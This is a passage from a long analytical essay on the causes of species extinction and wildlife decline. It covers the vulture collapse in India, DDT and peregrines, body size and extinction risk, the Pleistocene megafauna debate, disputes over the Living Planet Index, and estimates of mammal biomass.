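Frank and Sudarshan compared districts that had been good vulture habitat with districts that had not, because incomes, medicine and much else in India also changed between the years before and after the vulture collapse. Death rates in the two groups moved in parallel from 1988 to 1993 and then diverged. By 2000–2005 the former vulture districts had 0.48 more deaths a year per 1,000 people than the other districts' trend would predict, an increase of 4.7%. Frank and Sudarshan put the total at 104,386 extra deaths a year. Applying the rate to all 430 million people in their sample would give about 206,000, so the published total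 seems to apply it to only about half of them.

Other evidence fits this explanation. Death rates rose most in vulture districts with many livestock, faecal bacteria more than doubled in urban water, and national sales of rabies vaccine climbed after 1996. But nobody had counted vultures district by district before the collapse, so range maps had to substitute for counts. Nobody had systematically counted feral dogs before 2012, so the link through dogs is mostly circumstantial. The registers also missed about half of all deaths.

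The size of the effect depends on the method. The estimate for 2000–2005 is 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 if the analysis allows for each state's own trend, and 1.26 if it does not. Allowing for these trends in a larger sample of 324 districts lowers the estimate to about 0.2, which is not clearly different from zero, although the effect in towns remains. The comparison districts probably lost some vultures too, which would make the estimate too low. The loss of the vultures very probably caused many deaths, but the figure of 100,000 a year is much less certain.

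### DDT and the peregrine falcon

Diclofenac breaks down quickly, and vultures died because they kept ingesting fresh doses. The insecticide DDT, which farmers used heavily after the Second World War, harmed birds of prey by building up in their bodies. It lasts for years and dissolves in fat, so animals store it faster than they get rid of it. If a fish eats ten times its own weight in plankton and keeps all the DDT, its body holds ten times the plankton's concentration. A bird that eats ten times its weight in such fish, and also keeps all the DDT, ends up with a hundred times the plankton's concentration. In a Long Island salt marsh in 1967, George Woodwell and colleagues measured 0.04 parts per million of DDT in plankton and up to 75 in a gull.

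The peregrine falcon is also near the top of its food chain, because it eats other birds. During the Second World War, the British government had about 600 peregrines shot to protect pigeons that carried military messages, but the population largely recovered within a decade. Around 1960, pigeon racers complained that there were too many peregrines. The survey that followed, led by the biologist Derek Ratcliffe, found that fewer than half of the pre-war pairs were left by 1963.

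Ratcliffe had noticed broken eggs in nests. He weighed shells in old collections, allowing for the size of each egg, and reported in 1967 that British peregrine shells had suddenly become about 19% lighter in the late 1940s, when DDT came into use. Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson found the same change at the same time in American birds of prey. They also showed that herring gulls' eggs with more of these chemicals had thinner shells. Experimenters then fed captive kestrels DDE, which DDT turns into in the body, and the birds laid eggs with shells about 10% thinner. DDE disrupts the supply of calcium to the shell, and thin shells crack under the parent's weight.

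In Britain, thin shells appeared almost a decade before the population crashed, so they do not explain the whole decline. The crash came after 1955, when farmers began to treat seed with dieldrin, a chemical related to DDT but more poisonous, which killed adult birds. Many specialists therefore blame dieldrin for most of the British decline and DDT for most of the North American one.

Britain began to restrict dieldrin on seed in 1962, and the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. In North America, where peregrines had stopped breeding east of the Mississippi, biologists and falconers released more than 6,000 captive-bred birds. The United States took the peregrine off its endangered list in 1999, and Britain now has more pairs than before the Second World War.

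### Pesticides and farmland birds

Newer pesticides don't build up in birds as DDT did, but they may still reduce bird numbers by poisoning birds or killing the insects they eat. Europe's farmland birds declined by 57% between 1980 and 2016, according to Stanislas Rigal and colleagues (2023), who used counts from more than 20,000 sites in 28 countries. They concluded that intensive farming, particularly its use of pesticides and fertilisers, was the main cause.

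That analysis can't show how much of the decline was due to pesticides. Farmers who spray more also tend to use more fertiliser, drain wet ground, remove hedges and cut hay earlier, and each of these can harm birds. Rigal and colleagues measured the area of farms that spend heavily on inputs such as pesticides and fertilisers, so their analysis can't separate the effects of the two.

Studies have also linked neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides, to declines in birds. In the Netherlands, Caspar Hallmann and colleagues (2014) found that insect-eating birds declined by an average of 3.5% a year where surface water contained more than 20 billionths of a gram per litre of the neonicotinoid imidacloprid. The pattern remained after they allowed for several changes in land use, and it was absent before farmers adopted the chemical. In the United States, Yijia Li and colleagues (2020)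 estimated that neonicotinoids reduced grassland birds by 4% a year and insect-eaters by 3% a year between 2008 and 2014, compared with what their numbers would otherwise have been.

Experiments can isolate the chemical's effects from those of other farming practices, but they cover only a few birds for a short time. Margaret Eng and colleagues (2019) gave migrating white-crowned sparrows as much imidacloprid as a few treated seeds contain. The birds lost 6% of their weight within hours and resumed their migration about three and a half days later than untreated birds. Such a delay could reduce breeding, but the experiment did not measure this.

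Together, these studies make it likely that pesticides are one of the main causes of the decline in farmland birds, but they do not establish how much of it pesticides caused. The birds' numbers fell by 57% in 36 years, or about 2.3% a year, which is far slower than the vultures' decline. Most of the species affected are still numerous.

### Why pollution has few recorded extinctions

Pollution affects about a fifth of the threatened species in Smith's table of causes but contributed to fewer than 4% of the recorded extinctions. One likely reason is that it can often be reversed. Most chemicals eventually break down once people stop using them, whereas rats introduced to an island stay there. The recoveries of the peregrine and of Nepal's vultures support this explanation, but India's vultures show that recovery depends on people actually stopping.

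Pollution also tends to affect some parts of a species' range more than others. Peregrines live on every continent except Antarctica, and many bred far from sprayed fields. The vultures had less protection, because they travelled widely and farmers treated cattle across most of their range. A snail confined to one stretch of river may have no clean refuge. Smith's figures leave out most snails, so they probably undercount extinctions caused by pollution.

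People may also act once they find the cause of a decline, and this was crucial for the vultures. But researchers had time to find the cause only because there had been so many birds. At a decline of 48% a year, a population of ten million would last about 25 years. A species with only 1,000 birds in 1994 would have been down to one or two when Oaks and colleagues published their result in 2004, and extinct by the time of the bans. Researchers would also have had too few fresh carcasses to test.

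Pollution has caused few extinctions so far, probably partly because most synthetic pesticides and drugs came into use after 1940, by which time hunters and introduced animals had already wiped out many of the most vulnerable species. The small number is therefore only weak evidence that pollution will cause few extinctions in future.

### Ignorance and indifference

The farmers wanted healthy cattle and gained nothing from the vultures' deaths, so the case fits the indifference model. But "indifference" suggests that people knew about the harm and gave it little weight, and nobody knew before 2004. Oaks said in Science News' *Vanishing Vultures* that no common medicine had previously been shown to cause an ecological disaster.

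Information can end a harm that people cause out of ignorance, but not one they already know about and accept. Three governments banned veterinary diclofenac within about two years of the discovery that it was killing vultures, which suggests that officials had not been indifferent to the birds. Mexico's government, by contrast, had known for decades that gillnets were killing vaquitas. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a farmer could switch to meloxicam at little cost, while a fisherman who gave up gillnets lost much of his catch.

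Some farmers and vets kept using diclofenac after the ban. Many may not have known that it harmed vultures, but those who did were putting quicker relief for a cow ahead of the birds. Even farmers who cared only about people had a reason to stop, because vultures eat carcasses that can spread disease. But the whole district shared this benefit, so no single farmer gained much by protecting vultures.

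The initial ignorance of the danger was also partly avoidable, because regulators had approved the drug for cattle without testing it on the birds that would eat the carcasses. Frank and Sudarshan think it plausible that routine testing on such species would have prevented the collapse. Conservation groups are still campaigning to require new veterinary drugs to pass a test on vultures before they go on sale.

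## Body size and which pressure kills which species

Body size is a fair guide to what threatens a species. People tend to kill large animals directly, while small animals are more often threatened by habitat loss, especially if they can live in only one kind of habitat. Asia's vultures, like most large animals, breed slowly, so they could not replace the birds lost to even light poisoning.

Large animals are worth the effort of hunting. According to Nautilus, a mammoth supplied far more meat and fur than a hare, and it was too big to hide under a log. Most frogs and minnows are too small to be worth hunting, but an entire species may live in one valley, where a single dam or plantation can destroy its habitat. A species that feeds or nests in only one kind of vegetation can't move into the fields that replace that vegetation.

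How fast a species breeds determines how many extra deaths it can withstand. Bennett, Owens and colleagues (2005), in *Mechanisms of extinction in birds*, compare the California quail, which lays more than 20 eggs a year, with the wandering albatross, which waits over ten years to breed and then raises one chick every two years. About two-thirds of adult quail die each year, compared with fewer than 2% of adult albatrosses. At a 2% death rate, an albatross that has begun to breed lives for another 50 years on average, long enough to raise 25 chicks. If longlines kill another 5% of the adults each year, the average falls to 14 years, long enough for seven chicks, some of which will die before they can breed. The same extra 5% would shorten an adult quail's average life from about 18 months to 17. In Clark's model, slow population growth can also make exterminating a species more profitable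 than conserving it.

### Two routes to extinction in birds

Ian Owens and Peter Bennett tested these ideas on birds in 2000. Earlier researchers had looked for traits that would predict extinction risk from any cause, and their best models explained only about 10% of the variation between species, according to the University of Queensland (2000). Owens and Bennett instead used a database of more than 1,000 threatened species in 95 families to calculate the share of each family's species at risk from habitat loss and the share at risk from "human persecution" or introduced predators. They then compared families with different traits.

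| Trait of the family | Risk from habitat loss | Risk from people or introduced predators |
|---|---|---|
| Large body | Lower (p = 0.004) | Higher (p = 0.02) |
| Long generations for its size | No clear difference (p = 0.31) | Higher (p = 0.04) |
| Specialised breeding habitat | Higher (p = 0.01) | No clear difference (p = 0.31) |

The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the trait had no effect. Separating the causes raised the share of variation the model explained to about 50%.

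Habitat loss affected 70% of the species, and persecution or introduced predators affected 35%. Just over half faced only one of these threats, which implies that about a quarter faced both. Parrots, for example, face both because trappers catch them for the pet trade and farmers clear the forests they live in.

"Persecution" here includes hunting for food and capture for sale, as well as killing animals to be rid of them. Owens and Bennett grouped it with introduced predators because both add deaths to a population that would otherwise be stable. Their result therefore shows which birds can't withstand extra deaths, but not why the deaths occur. A slow-breeding bird is vulnerable both to hunters, who fit the use model, and to rats that people brought by accident, which fit the indifference model.

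The reason small birds suffer more from habitat loss is less clear. Bennett and colleagues suggest that small birds are more specialised, and cite a study in Costa Rica in which small insect-eating birds were less able than large ones to cross cleared land. Among the 828 bird species they examined from mainland Australia, threatened and extinct species used fewer than two feeding habitats on average, while secure ones used two or more. Decline could explain some of that difference, because a species that has disappeared from most of its range has fewer habitats left to feed in.

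### The largest and smallest vertebrates

Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2017), in *Extinction risk is most acute for the world's largest and smallest vertebrates*, extended the question to 27,647 species, of which 17% were threatened. Risk was lowest at a body weight of about 35 grams, roughly that of a sparrow. Above this weight, each tenfold increase raised the odds of being threatened by 27%. Below it, each tenfold decrease raised them by 177%. (The odds are the chance that a species is threatened divided by the chance that it is not.)

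The extra risk among small species came from bony fish, amphibians and reptiles. Among mammals and birds, risk rose with weight. This is consistent with Owens and Bennett, because small birds can be more exposed to habitat loss than large birds and still be safer overall.

A large range reduced the risk at any body size. Each tenfold increase in range cut the odds of being threatened by 77%. This is partly circular, because a small range is one of the Red List's criteria for classifying a species as threatened.

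Ripple and colleagues then counted the threats to 4,418 threatened vertebrate species. Hunting, trapping and fishing affected 1,946 of them and crop farming 1,945, but the threats varied with body size. Ninety percent of the threatened species heavier than 1 kg faced killing by people. Among the lightest fifth of each class, the most common threats included pollution, crop farming and logging.

The effect was strongest in mammals, where a tenfold increase in weight multiplied the odds that people killed a threatened species by about 11. If people killed half of the threatened mammal species weighing 1 kg, the model would imply that they killed 92% of those weighing 10 kg and 8% of those weighing 100 grams.

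Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2019) studied the largest species. They set a minimum of 100 kg for mammals and most fish and 40 kg for amphibians, reptiles and birds, which gave 362 living species. Of those with enough information, 70% were declining and 59% were threatened. Direct killing was a threat to 159 (98%) of the 162 threatened species whose threats were on record.

That figure overstates killing for use. The study's summary describes the threat as killing for meat or body parts, but the figure also includes accidental catches in fisheries (Reints, 2019, *We're Eating the Earth's Biggest Animals Into Extinction, Report Says*). It also counts every species that faces the threat, even if habitat loss is doing more harm.

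Large animals can recover when people stop killing them and leave them enough land. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report that Europe's grey wolves have increased by more than 1,800% since the 1960s, and link the return of the continent's large animals to greater human tolerance. But they calculate that about 47% of mammals weighing 10 kg or more are threatened worldwide.

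### Large mammals lost before 1500

About 2% of the largest vertebrate species have died out in the past 500 years, compared with 0.8% of all vertebrates, according to Oregon State University. The 2% figure is low partly because so many large species had already died out before then. In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) counted 351 mammal species that have died out in the past 126,000 years, of which only 80 were still alive in 1500.

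Svenning and colleagues sorted the losses over about the same period by weight. Their count leaves out marine mammals and species confined to islands.

| Typical adult weight | Species alive in the past 129,000 years | Extinct | Share extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 kg | 3,705 | 27 | 0.7% |
| 1–22 kg | 784 | 25 | 3% |
| 22–45 kg | 86 | 18 | 21% |
| 45–100 kg | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| 100–500 kg | 119 | 65 | 55% |
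| 500–1,000 kg | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| 1,000 kg or more | 48 | 40 | 83% |

More than half of the species weighing at least 45 kg disappeared, but only about 1% of those under 22 kg did. The extinct species included mammoths, giant ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats. Australia lost every land species of 50 kg or more. Africa lost the fewest, perhaps because its animals had evolved alongside human hunters and had learned or inherited a fear of them.

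### Hunting or climate

Timing is good evidence that people were involved. Andermann and colleagues found that extinction rates rose between 65,000 and 44,000 years ago in Australia, between 21,000 and 11,000 years ago in North America, and within the past 5,000 years in Madagascar. Each rise overlapped with or followed the estimated arrival of people. A worldwide change in climate should have affected all three places at about the same time.

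Earlier ice ages also count against the climate explanation. Svenning and colleagues point out that several were at least as severe as the last one, yet none killed large mammals so selectively. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they vanished from both.

Andermann and colleagues also tested how well different factors could reproduce the decline in the number of mammal species. Human population reproduced it with 96% accuracy and global temperature with 64%. Those scores are less impressive given that a model with a constant extinction rate scored 59%. Human numbers also rose over most of the period, so anything else that increased towards the present might fit nearly as well. And a single global temperature curve can't show a regional drought, as the researchers acknowledge. The separate dates for each continent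 are therefore stronger evidence than the 96% accuracy.

Supporters of the climate explanation point to rapid changes in vegetation at the end of the last ice age, and to the scarcity of sites where people clearly butchered the extinct animals. Some supposed evidence of hunting has also proved wrong. *Australia's First Peoples* re-examined a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo and concluded that somebody had made it after the bone dried out, and more likely after it fossilised.

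Slow overhunting would also leave few kill sites. Suppose a population of 100,000 mammoths could grow by 5% a year and hunters killed 6% a year. The population would shrink by 1% a year and last about 1,150 years. At the start, hunters would kill 6,000 animals a year across a continent, and archaeologists would find very few of the skeletons because most would not survive. Over 30 years, a hunter would see the herds shrink by only about a quarter, so people might not have known that the species was dying out. The hunters could keep this up only if they also had other food.

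Researchers remain divided over whether humans or climate caused the late Quaternary megafauna extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 82 named humans as the main cause, 82 named climate and 71 named a mixture. Most of the rest named no main cause. In ecology journals, 36% of papers named humans and 17% named climate. In journals on the geology and climate of the period, 31% named climate and 15% named humans. Most archaeology papers did not name a main cause. Among papers that did name one, climate's share fell from 44% in 2010–14 to 28% in recent years, while the share naming a mixture rose from 19% to 35%.

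Neither counting papers nor newer work has settled the question. *Destructive by nature* contrasts two elaborate recent models, one supporting climate as the cause and the other humans. In 2026, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* still described the South American evidence as inconclusive. Researchers agree much more about islands such as New Zealand, where nearly all of them hold people responsible.

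The case for a large human role looks stronger, mainly because the losses followed people from one continent to the next. Climate may have mattered more in northern Eurasia, where most studies favour it. The bias towards large animals suggests that hunting was a major part of the human role. People could also have caused extinctions in other ways, such as by burning vegetation, but burning should have harmed small, specialised species too, and very few small mammals disappeared.

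### What a count from 1500 leaves out

Svenning and colleagues list 57 species of land mammal that weighed a tonne or more. By the year 1000, 46 of them were extinct, including giant sloths that had died out thousands of years before hunters had guns. The other 11 are still alive. A register that starts in 1500 therefore includes none of the 46 extinctions. It does include Steller's sea cow, but that species lived in the sea and is not one of the 57.

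A rough calculation shows how much the starting date could change the share of extinctions linked to killing for use. Smith found that hunting, fishing, collecting and logging contributed to 135 of 291 recorded extinctions, or 46%. Adding the 271 mammals that died out before 1500 brings the total to 562. The share would then rise to 60% if hunting contributed to three-quarters of the added extinctions, or fall to 36% if it contributed to only a quarter. Starting in 1500 therefore understates killing for use if hunting contributed to more than 46% of the earlier extinctions, which is likely if the human explanation for them is broadly right.

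Adding birds would complicate this. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* dates the most intense wave of bird extinctions to around 1300, when people were settling Hawaii, New Zealand and other Pacific islands. The settlers brought rats, pigs and dogs, so an earlier starting date would also add many extinctions caused by introduced animals. The understatement is clearest for large mammals.

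### Where humans fit

Humans have traits from both sides of this pattern. An average adult weighs more than 45 kg, the usual threshold for a large mammal in studies of prehistoric extinctions, and large mammals mostly face deliberate killing. But hunters chose large animals for their meat and skins, so size is evidence for the use model only if the killer wants something that a human body supplies. Size is weak evidence about whether anyone would kill humans because they seemed a threat, or by accident.

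Slow breeding makes humans vulnerable to any lasting cause of extra deaths, whatever the motive. The world's population grew by only about 2% a year at its fastest, in the 1960s. A cause that killed an extra few per cent of people every year could therefore push deaths above births.

However, people live on every continent and can eat almost anything, which makes them less vulnerable than the small specialists that die out when somebody clears one forest. But a wide range protects a species only from local threats, and it did not save India's vultures from diclofenac.

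A large population mainly delays extinction, and by how much depends on how fast it declines. If the human population shrank by 1% a year, eight billion people would last about 2,300 years. If it shrank by 40% a year, as India's white-rumped vultures did, they would last about 45 years, and a population of only eight million would last about 31.

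## Population decline, extinction and the weight of wild and farmed animals

A count of extinctions gives every species equal weight and leaves out declines in species that survive. The passenger pigeon, which once numbered in the billions, and Brazil's cryptic treehunter, which ornithologists knew from only two sites, each add one to the total. India's white-rumped vultures declined by 99.9% and Antarctic blue whales by 99.8%, but neither is counted because both survive. To capture such declines, researchers measure changes in population or in biomass, the total weight of all living members of a group. The choice of measure matters for the question of motive because the causes that remove the most animals are not necessarily those that eliminate the most species.

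### The Living Planet Index

The best-known measure of population change is the Living Planet Index, which the conservation organisation WWF publishes every two years with the Zoological Society of London (ZSL). It covers only vertebrates. A "population" here means one species in one area, so elephants in Tanzania and elephants in South Africa count separately. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026*, published in October, puts the average fall between 1970 and 2022 at 73%. According to ZSL's *Living Planet Index*, the figure covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species, and the average fall was steeper in fresh water (85%), Africa (80%), and Latin America and the Caribbean (95%).

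The index measures the average change in size across wildlife populations, not the number of animals lost or how many populations are shrinking. Newspapers often misreport such figures as the share of the world's wildlife that has vanished. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that 50% of the populations were declining, 43% were increasing and 7% were stable.

The index is an average of ratios. For each population, researchers divide the number of animals in one year by the number the year before. They then take the geometric mean, which means multiplying the n ratios together and taking the nth root:

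index this year = index last year × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

The index starts at 1 in 1970, and by 2022 it had fallen to 0.27.

Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 10 while another stays at 10,000. The ratios of final to initial population are 0.1 and 1. Their geometric mean is about 0.32, so the average decline is 68%. The total number of animals falls by only 0.9%, from 10,100 to 10,010. The table adds three more cases. The black rhino figures come from Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022).

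| Populations | Change in the number of animals | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| One falls from 100 to 10; one stays at 10,000 | −0.9% | −68% |
| Black rhinos, 1980–2017: Tanzania's fall from 3,795 to 160; Botswana's rise from 30 to 50 | −95% | −74% |
| Ten populations of 100: one falls to 1; nine do not change | −10% | −37% |
| One rises from 100 to 200; one falls from 100 to 50 | +25% | 0% |

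The average can therefore be far above or below the true loss of animals. It is still a reasonable way to summarise populations, because they grow and shrink by multiplication and the average treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite changes.

The average can also fall by 73% while half of the populations are stable or growing, if the declines are much larger than the increases. For example, it would fall by 73% if half of all populations grew by 50% and the other half shrank by 95%.

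The index also gives more weight to regions and groups with many species, because researchers have counted animals far more often in Europe and North America than in the tropics, where most species live. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, found that the index fell by 58% between 1970 and 2012 with these weights and by 20% without them. The weights correct for the imbalance in records, but they also let a small number of tropical records change the global figure greatly.

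The headline figure was 69% in 2022 and 73% in both 2024 and 2026. Each time the researchers add populations or change the rules for including them, the whole trend since 1970 shifts. For example, the 2022 edition included species living outside their native range, but later editions exclude them. Ritchie therefore warns against reading the figures as a recent drop followed by a pause.

### The dispute over the 73% figure

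A few populations with very steep declines account for much of the average decline. In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020) found that leaving out these populations, less than 3% of the total, turned the average decline into an increase. When they separated out both extreme declines and extreme increases, the remaining 98.6% of populations showed no overall trend. Some groups among these were still declining strongly, most clearly in the Indo-Pacific region.

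The team behind the index now runs a similar test for each edition, but it removes the steepest increases as well as the steepest declines. According to Our World in Data, leaving out the most extreme 10% of populations reduces the fall from 73% to 64%. Such tests show how much the average depends on a few cases, but many of the steep declines they exclude are surely real.

Populations with short records make a bigger difference. When the team left out those with less than ten years of data, the fall shrank from 73% to 40%. *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) explains how sparse records can produce a decline that never happened. Suppose two surveys follow a population that always has three animals. Both start with a correct count of three, but one later counts five and the other counts one. The errors are the same size,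 but the geometric mean of the ratios, 5/3 and 1/3, is about 0.75, so the index would show a 25% fall.

Zeros cause a different problem, because nobody can calculate a ratio from a population of zero. The index team therefore adds 1% of the population's average size to every count in a series that contains a zero. A population that goes from 100 to zero then seems to fall about a hundredfold, but adding a different percentage would change the size of that fall. Zeros are also more common at the end of a series than at the beginning, since biologists rarely start counting where there are no animals. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros from an earlier version of the data, the global decline shrank from 67% to 48%.

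They also found that a few early records could affect all later years, because the index multiplies each year's change by the previous value. Four counts of one viper population, made between 1974 and 1977, represented all the reptiles and amphibians of Europe, North Africa and northern Asia. The index for the region's land animals ended 17% below its starting level with those counts and 72% above it without them.

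The index team answered the critics in McRae, Marconi and colleagues' *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*. They had already dropped the viper population in 2020. They recalculated the global index from 1980, 1990 and 2000 and found an average decline of 2.5–2.8% a year whichever date they chose, so the sparse data of the 1970s can't explain the trend. On zeros, they pointed out that the published method caps any year-to-year change at tenfold, and that the critics had switched this cap off. Some zeros also record real local extinctions, which an index of decline should include.

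Their main objection was that removing sparse records replaces one bias with another. Under the critics' rules, the index would lose 18% of its land populations in Europe and northern Asia but 79% of those in Central and South America, where only 172 would remain. Toszogyova and colleagues think the weights can make up for this, but weights can't restore information about species no longer in the sample, and 172 populations is a small sample for one of the most species-rich regions on Earth.

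In the newest criticism, *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026) examined 1,623 series from the index's African land data and found that 65% had only two, three or four counts. The series with two counts included large jumps and drops between neighbouring years, some tenfold, which are more likely to be counting errors than real changes. In series with seven or more counts, the average population was growing or close to stable. Of the 14 species with the best data, only the black rhino was declining in most places.

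All 14 of those species are mammals, though, and McRae and colleagues note that good data come more often from protected areas. They also cite sparse records from surveys of 42 kinds of African birds of prey, which were repeated after 20 to 40 years and found widespread declines. Excluding series with only two counts would remove all of these records.

Both sides accept that the result depends heavily on how researchers treat short records and zeros, and there is no complete count against which to check either version. The known statistical problems mostly exaggerate the decline, so 73% is probably too high for the populations in the database. It may not be too high for vertebrates in general. Toszogyova and colleagues acknowledge that people turned many habitats into farms or towns before anyone had counted the animals there, and that researchers rarely go back to record what is missing.

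That gap also affects the evidence on causes. In the study of 3,129 populations from the same database, exploitation was a slightly more common threat than habitat loss. Fisheries managers have a practical reason to keep counting fish, but hardly anyone monitors wildlife in a field after it is ploughed. The database may therefore understate habitat loss and the share of the decline that fits the indifference model.

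### How decline differs from extinction

*The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* describes falling numbers as a leading indicator of extinction, because a species nearly always becomes scarce before it dies out. But most declines don't have to end in extinction. ZSL reports that wild tigers increased from about 3,200 in 2010 to roughly 5,700 in 2025. The green sea turtle went from Endangered to Least Concern in 2025, after 50 years of conservation work. An extinct species cannot recover, so a large decline and an extinction are different kinds of loss even when they involve the same number of animals.

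Invasive species are the most common recorded cause of extinction, whereas exploitation is the most common threat in the study of 3,129 populations.

### The weight of mammals

The total weight of animals also shows losses that an extinction count misses. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes.

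The study's abstract reports only that the weight of wild mammals has fallen more than twofold. Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), an announcement from the lead researchers' institute, puts the fall at about 70%, to 60 million tonnes. These are compatible, since a fall from 200 to 60 million tonnes is more than threefold. The table gives the weight of each group in millions of tonnes. The figures for humans and land mammals come from Pinnock (2025), *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals*. The figures for domesticated mammals are the combined totals for humans and domesticated mammals minus the figures for humans.

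| Group | 1850 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
| Humans | 50 | 420 |
| Domesticated mammals | 150 | 680 |

The two wild groups add up to 180 million tonnes in 1850 rather than 200, presumably because of rounding.

In the table, wild mammals lost about 140 million tonnes of biomass while humans and domesticated mammals gained 900 million, so most of the gain did not come from replacing wild mammals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) attributes the difference to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, higher-yielding crops and land cleared for livestock. Pinnock reports that the average person also weighs about 30% more than in 1850.

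### How researchers estimate the totals

The total weight of humans is the easiest to work out. Multiplying 7.95 billion people by an average of 50 kilograms, which allows for children, gives 398 million tonnes. For livestock, researchers multiply the United Nations' figures for the number of cattle, pigs and sheep in each country by a typical weight for the region.

The total weight of wild land mammals is much harder to estimate. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) found population estimates for only 392 species, about 6% of the total, nearly all from Red List assessments. For the rest, it uses a statistical model trained to predict a species' total weight from its body size, range, diet, relatives and risk of extinction. The result depends on the model less than the small number of species suggests, because those 392 species make up 55% of the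 estimated weight. Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025) calculates that ten species, led by the white-tailed deer and the wild boar, account for about 40% of the total weight.

Luca Santini and colleagues objected that Red List population figures are unsuited to this purpose. Greenspoon and colleagues replied that their totals are uncertain but still the best available. The uncertainty is large. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 13–38 million tonnes for wild land mammals other than bats, and the 2023 census gives 20–80 million for marine mammals. If both were at the top of their ranges, wild mammals would weigh nearly 120 million tonnes, and the fall since 1850 would be about 40% instead of 70%. That is unlikely, but it may be why the abstract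 is more cautious than the announcement. The comparison with livestock is much safer, because even 120 million tonnes would be less than a fifth of the weight of domesticated mammals.

The figures for 1850 are even weaker. According to Pinnock, the researchers had historical population estimates for just 37 large land species out of about 6,400. They assumed that the species without records weighed as much in 1850 as they do today. Since many of those species have probably declined, the true loss on land is likely larger than the table shows.

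For whales and other marine mammals, the researchers used a model based on population estimates and catch records. Such models calculate how large the original population must have been to leave the number alive today, given births and recorded kills. Incomplete catch records make that original population look too small. Many species have no such records, and *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales*, a separate study, had to assume that 47 species were as numerous before whaling as they are now.

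Estimates for earlier periods are even less certain. Our World in Data cites 120 million tonnes of wild land mammals 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago, before farming had spread. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the media and campaign groups have largely ignored how uncertain these estimates are.

### Poultry and wild birds

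Poultry weigh about 30 million tonnes, probably more than all wild birds combined, but how much more is unclear. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues (2018) estimated the weight of wild birds in two ways. They multiplied about 300 billion birds by an average of 80 grams, which gave 24 million tonnes. They also extrapolated from the weights and densities of around 900 species to all the others, which gave 5 million tonnes. Their final estimate was the geometric mean, 11 million tonnes.

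With that figure, poultry outweigh wild birds by nearly three to one. If wild birds weigh 24 million tonnes, poultry are only slightly ahead, and if they weigh the 3 million tonnes that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the ratio is ten to one. The ratio is uncertain mainly because the number of wild birds is uncertain. Our World in Data cites a later estimate of 50 billion birds, with a range from 3.9 billion to 2.1 trillion. These figures all describe recent decades, so they don't show how much the total weight of wild birds has fallen.

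### Whaling and the loss on land

The difference between decline and extinction is greatest at sea. The weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, yet only about 2% of their species died out in the same period, according to Greenspoon and colleagues. There are roughly 130 species of marine mammal, so 2% is two or three. (Steller's sea cow had already gone.)

Whaling explains how so much weight could disappear with so few extinctions. Pinnock reports that blue, fin, humpback and sperm whales once made up 80% of the weight of all marine mammals. Today's roughly 80,000 mature humpbacks, at about 30 tonnes each, weigh 2.4 million tonnes, almost as much as the world's 45 million white-tailed deer. Whalers killed most of the great whales but wiped out none of these four species, partly because the last ones were hard to find and partly because governments stopped the hunt.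 Marine mammals have regained some weight since the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

In the table, marine mammals lost 90 million tonnes and land mammals 30 million, so roughly three-quarters of the loss was at sea. The Weizmann Institute of Science blames the marine loss on industrial hunting, which was killing for use. The open ocean was not converted to farmland. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that fish and marine mammals in the upper ocean together weigh at least 40% less than in 1850, and they name fishing and whaling as the main causes of the ocean's losses.

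Clearing land can account for at most the other quarter of the mammals' loss, and probably much less. African elephants alone weighed about 20 million tonnes in 1850, as much as all wild land mammals weigh today. Savanna elephants, which make up most of those left, now weigh 1.3 million tonnes. The decline of elephants therefore equals more than half of the net loss on land. Ivory hunters caused a large part of that decline, but farmers and herders also took over much of the elephants' range, and no published figure separates the two causes.

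An obvious weakness of this estimate is that the researchers assumed no change in most land species. But the error would have to be very large to alter the result. For the loss on land to match the loss at sea, land mammals would have had to weigh 110 million tonnes in 1850, which is more than twice the estimate and more than Our World in Data's figure for 10,000 years ago.

The starting date matters more. By 1850 farmers had been clearing forests in Europe and Asia for thousands of years, while industrial whaling had barely begun. Starting the comparison earlier would give land clearance a larger share, but would also include more of the large land mammals that people hunted.

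Measuring by weight also favours the use model, because people tend to kill large animals directly and small ones by changing their habitat. A dam that wiped out dozens of snail species would not show up in any global total. Nor would the loss of the vaquita, since the last ten or so together weigh about as much as one cow. A list of extinct species has the opposite fault. It gives the loss of a snail species from a single shoal at least as much importance as the killing of all the whales that hunters took without driving a species extinct.

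### What weight shows about motive

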